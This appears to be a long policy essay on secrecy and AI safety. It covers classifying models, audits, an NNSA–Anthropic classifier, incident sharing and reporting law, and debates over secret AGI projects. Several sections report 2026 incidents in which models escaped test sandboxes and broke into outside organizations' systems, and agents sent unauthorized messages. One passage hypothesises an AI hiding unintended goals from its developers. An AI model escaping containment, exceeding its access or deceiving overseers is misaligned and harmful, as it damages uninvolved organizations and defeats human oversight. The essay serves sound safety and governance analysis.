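Under present rules, the American government can classify only information it owns or controls, so it could not simply declare a private company's model secret. It could classify a model built for it under contract, or Congress could pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act. Either step would affect who could test the model and what happened to the testers' findings.

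Every tester would need a clearance and a need-to-know. Background checks can take months, while some evaluators now have only days to test a model. A government could avoid this delay by clearing a permanent group in advance, but the group would be small, and some of the best people might refuse to join. Six of the 11 experts invited to review the Clipper chip declined.

Many foreign researchers would lose access altogether. Four of the five researchers who wrote *Expanding External Access*, including Charnock, work at institutions in Britain or Belgium. Britain's AI Security Institute might keep its access through an intelligence-sharing agreement, but academics elsewhere probably would not. Such exclusions can be broad; the export-control order of June 2026 applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

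Testers would also have to work on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to outside networks. They would need to travel to a secure site, get approval for their software and leave their notes behind. AI Frontiers warns that isolated networks could slow development and deter talented staff, and the same would apply to evaluators. But isolation would also make it much harder for a model under test to attack computers elsewhere.

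If the models were classified, government officials would review any report before publication. A company can already block or edit some findings, but METR could tell readers about the restrictions on its work. A cleared tester might not be allowed to reveal that a test took place.

The most serious loss for science would be independent replication. According to Charnock and colleagues, researchers can repeat an evaluation only if they keep access to the same version of a model after newer ones replace it. Repeated tests make it harder for developers to publish only their best results. Companies already make replication difficult by withdrawing old models. Classification would limit it to cleared teams, although a government could pay two of them to check each other, much as Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's weapon designs.

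Classification would matter most for models that the public can now use. Thousands of people with different skills and motives can try a public model without first persuading anyone that their idea is worth testing. A cleared group could examine a model much more deeply but would struggle to match that variety.

### Audits and controlled access

Accountants and product-testing laboratories examine confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent auditors to do the same for AI companies. Auditors would check a company's staff, computers and decision-making as well as its models. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

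The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, a time-limited audit of a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole organization. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

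This leaves a gap where outsiders have the least reason to trust a developer. An auditor at the lower levels may not notice that a company is deliberately misleading them. Conclusions can also go out of date within days or weeks as the company changes its systems. Several people who worked on the proposal belong to organizations that evaluate AI and would benefit from a larger market for audits. They acknowledge that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise and that auditors may depend on the companies that pay them.

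The RUSI study, supported by Google, starts from the developer's fear that giving outsiders access will expose its secrets. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its "Access–Risk Matrix" maps six kinds of access, from sending prompts to using the company's computing infrastructure, against seven security risks, such as theft of the model and accidental exposure of information. It then matches the risks with precautions, such as access that expires when the work ends.

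A company could use the matrix to protect one sensitive component instead of refusing access to everything. But all seven categories concern harm that access might cause, so a developer who consulted only the matrix would miss the danger of testing too shallowly. Hurel and colleagues also list need-to-know as a security principle, and this rule could stop an evaluator from following an unexpected lead.

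Evaluators also have secrets, including test questions that they need to keep out of the developer's training data. Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as a case where the evaluator needs information that the model's owner wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private. For instance, a developer might want to see the test questions to check a damaging result.

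Cryptographic and hardware methods could let a developer and an outside tester work together without revealing everything to each other. A secure enclave is a part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading its contents. The developer could load the model into it, the tester could load the questions, and only the agreed results would come out. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a score came from a particular model while keeping the weights secret.

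According to Charnock and colleagues, these tools need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale, and secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. The tools also suit a fixed set of questions better than an open-ended investigation, and a proof that a test ran correctly does not show that the tester asked the right questions.

### A nuclear test that depended on secrets

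In some fields, people without access to secrets cannot test a model properly. An AI company needs to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but much of the relevant information is classified. Employees without security clearances cannot write the most realistic test questions or judge how dangerous an accurate answer would be.

In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA specialists tested Claude models in a classified setting, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into these two groups.

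The NNSA could not share its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its customers' conversations, so they used artificial conversations instead. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier had sorted about 96 per cent of these correctly in preliminary tests, detecting 94.8 per cent of the dangerous ones and raising no false alarms.

Those results are good, but the classifier still missed about one dangerous conversation in 19. The lack of false alarms in a small test is also weak evidence of how it would perform in ordinary use. If one conversation in a million were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in a thousand, it would produce about a thousand false alarms for every real case. Anthropic said that the classifier, once in use, wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

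The partnership worked because the government did not have to share the secrets themselves. Cleared specialists turned them into a list of warning signs that uncleared engineers could use. But independent researchers cannot check whether the list is complete.

Secret knowledge could help with cyber tests too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted to test whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. An intelligence agency that already knew of suitable flaws could build the test without buying any.

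## How AI companies share safety lessons

When a company discovers a flaw in its own model, other companies benefit only if somebody tells them. Companies had good reason to want such warnings in the summer of 2026, when models that several of them were testing broke into the computers of real organizations. No classification rules applied, so the companies' behaviour shows how much they share when only business interests, the law and their reputations limit what they disclose.

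### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and began attacking Hugging Face on about 10 July. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face and published what it called preliminary findings (OpenAI, 2026).

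Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw AI agents exchanging unauthorized messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, after the agents overloaded part of its research network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that investigation did not know about the messages or understand their significance. They fixed the immediate problem, and the tests resumed.

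OpenAI did not blame secrecy rules for this. Even without formal compartments, a company can fail to connect facts held by different teams, the same failure Szilard complained about in the Manhattan Project. OpenAI has since set clearer rules for raising concerns and deciding who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

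Others in the industry wanted more detail immediately. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. By 29 July, according to Fortune, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post. In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement.

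METR and Redwood Research published an independent report the same day, but they had agreed to limits on what they could examine. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the two groups could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had investigated. Those dates exclude the warning signs in May and the discovery on 19 July. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI to learn who at the company knew what, and when.

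### How one disclosure led to others

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement and before the full report was out, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. The two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other laboratories to search their records too.

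This is the best evidence from that summer that sharing improves safety. Anthropic had had the records of these incidents for up to three months, and its staff found them within two days once they knew what to look for. They needed to know only that another company's models had escaped from a test that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI could share that without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

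Other companies learned of their incidents from a supplier. All three of Anthropic's incidents had involved tests built by Irregular, a contractor that also worked for OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Irregular alerted the affected developers in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Meta confirmed an incident in early August, and Google did not confirm until mid-September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems. Irregular then said that the breaches in its tests at all four companies were part of the same issue.

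Until then, the public had reason to think that several companies had independently lost control of their models. Constantin argues that a faulty test environment at one supplier is a different kind of problem. Irregular's other customers needed to know about the test environment more than about any particular model, but the companies' separate announcements made it harder to see that the incidents were connected. The Hugging Face breach was a different failure because it began in OpenAI's own test environment.

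A quick search can also miss incidents. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its first review had overlooked (KSL, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*). By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*), more than 3,000 times as many records as in July.

The published cases are a small part of the total. Axios reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many not yet public. Most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody could usefully read tens of thousands of warnings, so companies also need a way to pick out the few that matter to others.

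### What companies publish and what they share privately

The table lists the main ways in which information about a model's dangers leaves the company.

| Channel | Who receives the information | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| System cards and research papers | Anyone | Whatever the company decides to publish |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests of each other's models | The two companies | Both companies' findings |
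| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | General updates |
| California incident reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
| California summaries of risks from internal use | The same office | Nothing under the public records law |
| European Union incident reports | EU and, where necessary, national authorities | No routine publication |

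When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. Some cards include unflattering results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 disclosed that the model had tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs, in experiments where it could not otherwise complete the task. A rival can use such a figure to decide what to test for. But a company may never write a card for a model it doesn't release, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype.

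In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Each company had spent years developing tests that the other had not used. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude often refused to answer factual questions when it was unsure, which reduced errors but made it less useful. The exchange showed that direct rivals could examine each other's products and publish criticism, but neither company had to expose an unreleased model.

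The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded nonprofit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). Vulnerabilities include ways to get around a model's safeguards, and threats include attempts to steal or manipulate a model. Capabilities of concern are dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or operating without human control.

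Sharing under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is voluntary. The member companies' lawyers helped decide what the agreement would cover, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's later *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of successful attacks on safeguards, and improved safety procedures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the details of how members used the agreement were unclear.

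OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, but neither company's main public account of the 2026 incidents mentions a warning through it. Anthropic says OpenAI's public announcement prompted its search. Members may have also exchanged information privately, but the announcement is the only channel known to have worked. The announcement also reached companies outside the Forum, including Chinese developers and Elon Musk's xAI.

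### Why the law did not require a public report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that the law covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

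That exclusion is partly justified, because a company that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave should not have to report every time it succeeds. But the models in this case left the test and attacked a company that had not agreed to take part. A law meant to gather warnings of disasters should cover precursors like this, but this law did not, because nobody had been hurt.

Even a reportable incident would not automatically have reached other developers. Under the text published by CounselStack, the state may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not have to warn companies with similar models. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Large developers must summarize the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The state must let only staff with a "specific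 need to know" see these reports. The yearly public summary must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Its code of practice sets deadlines as short as two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about Hugging Face, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research institute GovAI. But GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation. An official might receive a prompt report and still have only the company's explanation of what went wrong.

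A presentation by the Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as typically one-way, from industry to the authorities. This helps a regulator decide whether to act, but leaves the regulator to pass on the lesson. The ministry responsible for the RBMK knew about the 1975 Leningrad accident, but the crews of other reactors were still not warned.

The US government tightened its demands in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website instead of filling in a practice form. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.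 A defence official may be well placed to protect sensitive reports, but other companies will learn from them only if his process shares the lessons with those companies.

Some politicians want wider sharing. In late October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, arguing that their lessons should not stay within one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

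### Why companies hold back safety research

Companies also keep some safety research to themselves. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collects evidence from three leading laboratories, using published reports and conversations with current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Another former employee, Steven Adler, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to the most extreme risks. Leo Gao, a researcher still at the company, thought it published most of its work on those risks.

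The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, though the policy was not specific to safety. Researchers at Anthropic told the essay's author that they were generally free to publish but had to weigh the effort of doing so. These accounts come from a few people and predate the 2026 incidents. They show that companies withhold some safety work, but not how much of it would have helped others. The essay accepts that lack of time may explain most of the unpublished research.

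Commercial motives can discourage companies from sharing safety lessons, as in the self-driving car industry. In a 2025 interview study that the essay quotes, Sandhaus and colleagues asked people in the industry why companies were reluctant to share crash data. Interviewees treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, since the first company to solve a problem could be the first to reach the market. One guessed that everybody was "hoping they have the only dataset that has all the secret information". Interviewees also worried that shared data would reveal how their systems worked. An AI company could have the same reason to hide a method that makes its models more reliable, because customers pay for reliability.

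Companies that disclose incidents also face legal risks. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach after OpenAI disclosed it, and members of Congress demanded its records. Both responses were reasonable, but a company's lawyers could conclude that saying less is safer. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information. Protecting companies from liability for sharing would reduce this fear, though a law that also protected them from liability for the accident itself would remove a reason to prevent it.

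Concern for reputation can make companies less willing to disclose safety problems, or more willing. A former OpenAI policy researcher told the essay's author that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. But a frightening disclosure can advertise a model's power. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, criticized OpenAI's first announcement on these grounds in Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an interest in embarrassing American companies, but his suspicion is reasonable. The incidents were still real, since Hugging Face had detected the attack itself.

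Security is the strongest reason to withhold details. Publishing a working method for bypassing a public model's safeguards would help criminals immediately, and Anthropic withheld most transcripts of its incidents to protect the organizations involved. But security is a reason to withhold far fewer facts than companies may want to hide. It supports keeping an attack method secret until someone has fixed the weakness, but not hiding that an attack happened.

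### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Warning each other about a dangerous flaw is unlikely to break this rule. The legal risk grows if companies also exchange prices or release dates, or jointly agree to hold a product back. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished this technical information from information about prices and business plans.

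On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the plaintiffs claimed the companies' public support for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The suit concerns the pace of development, so a ruling against the companies would not necessarily make it illegal to share incident reports, but it could make their lawyers more cautious about any meeting between rivals.

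In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts. Most of those who answered its question opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems sensible for incident reports, because an exemption broad enough to protect every discussion of safety could also protect companies that agreed on a weak standard or used safety as an excuse to exclude a smaller rival. Guidance could specify which technical facts companies may exchange and let them use an independent body to handle commercially sensitive information.

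### What nuclear operators built after two accidents

The American nuclear industry also failed to share a warning, even without Soviet secrecy. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered before the fuel was damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers. No such warning had reached the operators at Three Mile Island by March 1979, when a valve stuck open on a similar reactor there. They made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

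Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the Navy's first nuclear submarine, so he had experience of a closed military programme. INPO collects reports of failures, analyses them and sends the lessons to every member. Its inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants and visit each station roughly every two years. They share the results with the operator in confidence, partly because people speak more freely when they do not expect their words to appear in the press.

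INPO cannot fine an operator or close a plant, so it relies on other pressures. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor assessment can raise a plant's insurance costs. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the system *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO also had a strong regulator behind it. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO's repeated criticism did not change enough, and in 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the station after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticized the operating company's top management, and the company's chairman and president left in 1988.

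INPO gave some of its confidential reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not publish them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could refuse to release them under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials could therefore use information that the public could not see, so outsiders depend on the commission to notice when INPO is too lenient with its members.

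After Chernobyl, operators created an international counterpart to INPO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), at a meeting in Moscow in May 1989. It let specialists from Western plants visit Soviet-designed reactors, and Soviet specialists visit Western ones, before the Cold War had ended. WANO also keeps its reviews confidential. It has had less power than INPO because its members answer to many governments and insurers. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, members agreed to more frequent reviews, which suggests that the earlier system had been too weak.

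### Whether a closed club could work under classification

AI companies lack some of the conditions that helped INPO. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had their own territories and did not compete for the same customers, so they had little to lose by helping each other run safer plants. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly, and AI has no equivalent of the single nuclear regulator that could close a badly run plant. But AI companies share some of the nuclear operators' fear, because a disaster at one laboratory could bring restrictions on all of them.

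AI companies could still have a group for sharing safety lessons if their work were classified. Los Alamos and Livermore are rival weapons laboratories, yet their cleared scientists already review each other's weapons. A government could clear a few specialists at every AI company, give them a secure place to meet and require them to report incidents. Mandatory reporting might reveal more than the present voluntary system, and members could discuss attack methods that they would never publish.

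But the club would have to decide in advance whom to admit. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected the attack, and Irregular knew about a problem that affected four developers. A club of leading laboratories might not have included either company. Foreign members would be especially difficult to admit, although including them was the purpose of WANO. Specialists with security clearances might also be unable to explain a warning to the engineers without clearances who ran the tests.

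Secrecy would also weaken the pressure on companies to act. A chief executive might still be ashamed of a poor grade in front of other cleared executives, but insurers could not easily price a risk they were not allowed to examine. If the club's advice failed, members could appeal only to a government that might also be the company's main customer. At Peach Bottom, a regulator outside the club publicly closed the plant.

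A classified group for sharing safety lessons would need authority to issue public warnings without waiting to declassify a full report. Many warnings could be short. For example, Anthropic began its search in July, five weeks before OpenAI published the technical details, knowing only that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and reached another company's systems.

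## Proposals to build advanced AI in secret

Some writers want the US government to move the most advanced AI work into a closed national project before China can steal it. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be at least as good as the best humans at every mental task, and the superintelligence that might follow, which would be much smarter than any human. Their critics think secrecy would make such a project more likely to end in disaster, and both sides cite the Manhattan Project.

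### Aschenbrenner's case for a closed project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for building advanced AI in secret in 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he pointed out that a country that copied a finished model's weights would benefit from years of work and enormous spending. He was most worried about models that could do AI research. If China stole one, he argued, it could immediately start building the next, and any American lead would vanish.

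He also wanted to protect "algorithmic secrets", the methods that make training more efficient. He estimated that stealing these would help China as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. An employee can leak a method from memory, but he thought only dozens of people at each laboratory needed to know the details of any one breakthrough.

He believed a secure lead would give a country time for safety work. A country one or two years ahead could take an extra six months to make sure it could control its AI, but it would not dare to if its lead were only one or two months. In a companion chapter, *IV. The Project*, he wrote that the leaders might want to "spend some of our lead" on safety, but that rival companies would find it hard to agree to this. He expected a government-led project by 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers in a secure location.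 He suggested that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, and he did not want to repeat the wartime practice of keeping Congress uninformed.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) went further, describing all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. It also cited the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". If the laboratories are so exposed, they urgently need better security, but the lead that a closed project would protect may also be smaller than its supporters hope.

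A lead makes AI safer only if those who hold it are willing to give some of it up. Officials who built a project out of fear of China might be reluctant to do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests they could come to tolerate a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

Aschenbrenner's best historical example is graphite. In 1940, Enrico Fermi found that it would work as a reactor moderator, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A few months later, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. The German project had no published American figures to check against, so it turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. An American AI project closed to outside scientists could go wrong in the same way. But publication might not have helped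 the German project. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Soviet physicists published work on graphite as a moderator, and the foreign programmes that could have used it seem not to have noticed.

### What it would take to keep weights from a state

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes five levels of security for AI models defined by the research organization RAND. The lowest level stops amateurs. The highest, SL5, is meant to resist the most capable intelligence services, which can assign more than 1,000 specialists to an operation lasting years. Some of these specialists try to break into the network, while others recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery or analyse a building's electricity use for clues about the model.

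Aschenbrenner and AI Frontiers describe similar defences:

- Guards protect the data centres, and the computers inside are air-gapped. Aschenbrenner would apply this to the machines that run finished models as well as those that train them.
- Investigators check the whole hardware supply chain for hidden flaws.
- Staff undergo background checks and constant monitoring, and two people must approve any sensitive action.
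- The NSA or a similar agency keeps trying to break in.

Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory work does not require direct access to the weights, so SL5 rules would apply only to small groups. This matters for recruitment because, by one measure, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China, and many of them might not get a clearance.

People without direct access could use the model through a controlled connection, but Nevo said there was no reliable way to put a model online and be certain that nobody could extract its weights. A rival can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. Outside access therefore conflicts to some extent with weight security, though monitoring a few thousand researchers is much easier than monitoring millions of customers.

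Aschenbrenner thought only the government could provide enough protection. He cited an unnamed security expert who believed that China could probably steal the weights even after a private crash programme on security, and that reducing the chance below 10 per cent would more or less take a government project. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four approaches and thought legally enforced standards would offer the best protection against other states, at the greatest cost to industry. Under their plan, government inspectors would visit the laboratories and test their defences, whistleblowers would be protected, and the regulator could publicly name companies that broke the rules. The plan is based on industries such as nuclear power and chemicals and is untested in AI, but it would let a government demand very strong security without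 hiding what the models can do.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo also used to work at OpenAI. In 2025 he published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. He predicted how a secret project would go wrong if nobody changed course:

1. A company builds AGI and keeps it quiet. Kokotajlo estimated that the public already learned of new capabilities three to nine months late. He expected leaders to extend this delay because they feared a public backlash, faster competition or being shut down.
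2. A few dozen people have the job of finding out whether the AI is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials reads their reports and decides which concerns to dismiss and which remedies are too expensive.
3. The White House admits few outside experts because each one might leak. If an employee goes public, a president who has already approved the secrecy is likely to see a traitor.
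4. The AI has goals that its developers did not intend, and it tries to stop them from noticing. Kokotajlo thought that hurried, largely automated development would probably produce at least a few faults like this.
5. The small group concludes that the AI is safe when it is not.

The first three steps resemble what happened in earlier secret programmes. The fourth is the most speculative, and it has no parallel in nuclear engineering because a control rod cannot hide its own defect. More reviewers would try a wider range of tests, but they might not see through a deceptive AI. In a footnote, Kokotajlo gave rough odds for the outcomes, including a total of 40 per cent for four kinds of unintended misalignment. These odds add little to the argument, because they sum to only 95 per cent and include a category that he never defines.

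He compared the decisions ahead with one from the Manhattan Project, when physicists worried that the first bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations and decided the test was safe. He wrote that AI developers would have similar arguments, but with fewer calculations and more speculation, because no established theory predicts what goals a model will acquire in training.

Kokotajlo also feared what would happen if the AI worked perfectly. The few people in charge could use it to take over the government, or to avoid being held responsible for earlier recklessness. Aschenbrenner saw the same danger in private chief executives and trusted the government's chain of command and constitutional checks, but Kokotajlo thought senior officials would be part of the problem.

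### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

He had previously believed the opposite. He had thought that openness would intensify the race, which would then go to someone who neglected safety or used AI to seize power. He gave three reasons for changing his view:

- Competitors were already racing about as hard as they could, so announcements would make little difference. China would find out in any case.
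- He had thought of openness too simply, as if the only alternative to total secrecy were publishing the weights and code.
- He had underestimated the danger of concentrated power. He had hoped that good people would get to AGI first, but now thought that even good people would be tempted to abuse it.

He therefore proposed a compromise in which companies would keep their weights secret but publish what their best internal models can do. They would also publish a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to the models a company uses internally, and employees could criticize the safety case publicly without asking permission.

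The first reason is open to doubt. A company already working as hard as possible can still move people and computers to a new problem when it hears that a rival is close to solving it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that it began a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

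In the online discussion of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a reader objected that American companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Publication could therefore teach rivals things they would not otherwise learn, such as which research directions work. It could also help them raise money and give them answers to distil. Another participant replied that limiting access to 10,000 monitored researchers would greatly reduce misuse, and that people in the industry mostly knew what their rivals were doing anyway.

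### How much brainpower openness would add

Kokotajlo claimed that his proposal would bring "10x-1000x more brainpower" to checking safety cases, studying the models and solving technical safety problems. He did not show how he got these figures. The table gives a rough check, starting from 30 full-time insiders, which is one reading of "a few dozen".

| Group | Full-time equivalent | Compared with 30 insiders |
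|---|---|---|
| 10,000 outsiders working full time | 10,000 | 333 times |
| 10,000 outsiders working four hours a week | 1,000 | 33 times |
| 10,000 outsiders working one hour a week | 250 | 8 times |
| 3,000 cleared specialists working full time | 3,000 | 100 times |
| 300 cleared specialists working full time | 300 | 10 times |

The lower half of his range is plausible if many of the outsiders commit seriously. A thousandfold increase would take 30,000 full-time researchers, three times as many as he proposed to admit. Ten thousand people would also repeat much of each other's work, and most would see less of the model than an insider does. If AI systems end up doing most of the safety research, the number of humans will matter less than each group's computing power, and a company could easily buy more of it than its critics.

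A secret project could also employ far more than a few dozen people on safety. Between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists took part in the American bomb programme, according to an estimate Ord obtained from the Atomic Heritage Foundation. A government that cleared 3,000 specialists to look for dangers in AI would match the middle of Kokotajlo's range, and could give them the weights and training data. They could review each other's work, as the nuclear weapons laboratories do.

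However, a government would have to hire these people to work on safety and give them access across compartments. The Manhattan Project's thousands of scientists were there to build a bomb, and its rules kept most of them from seeing the whole project. Clearances would also exclude many foreigners, and if the project ignored a cleared specialist's warning, the specialist could not take it to the public. Secrecy reduces the variety and independence of the reviewers more than it limits their number.

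### A race model in which knowledge increases danger

Kokotajlo's earlier fear of openness has some support from game theory. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

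A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that capability matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2. The risk of disaster depends on what they know:

- **Neither team knows any capabilities, even its own.** Suppose both choose complete safety, and one then considers reducing it by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/2, but it already had a one-half chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss cancel out, so it has no reason to cut corners, and the risk is zero.
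- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2, and the more capable team wins. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk is 33 per cent.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows, so it sets *s* equal to the gap between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. The gap is often small, and the risk is 42 per cent.

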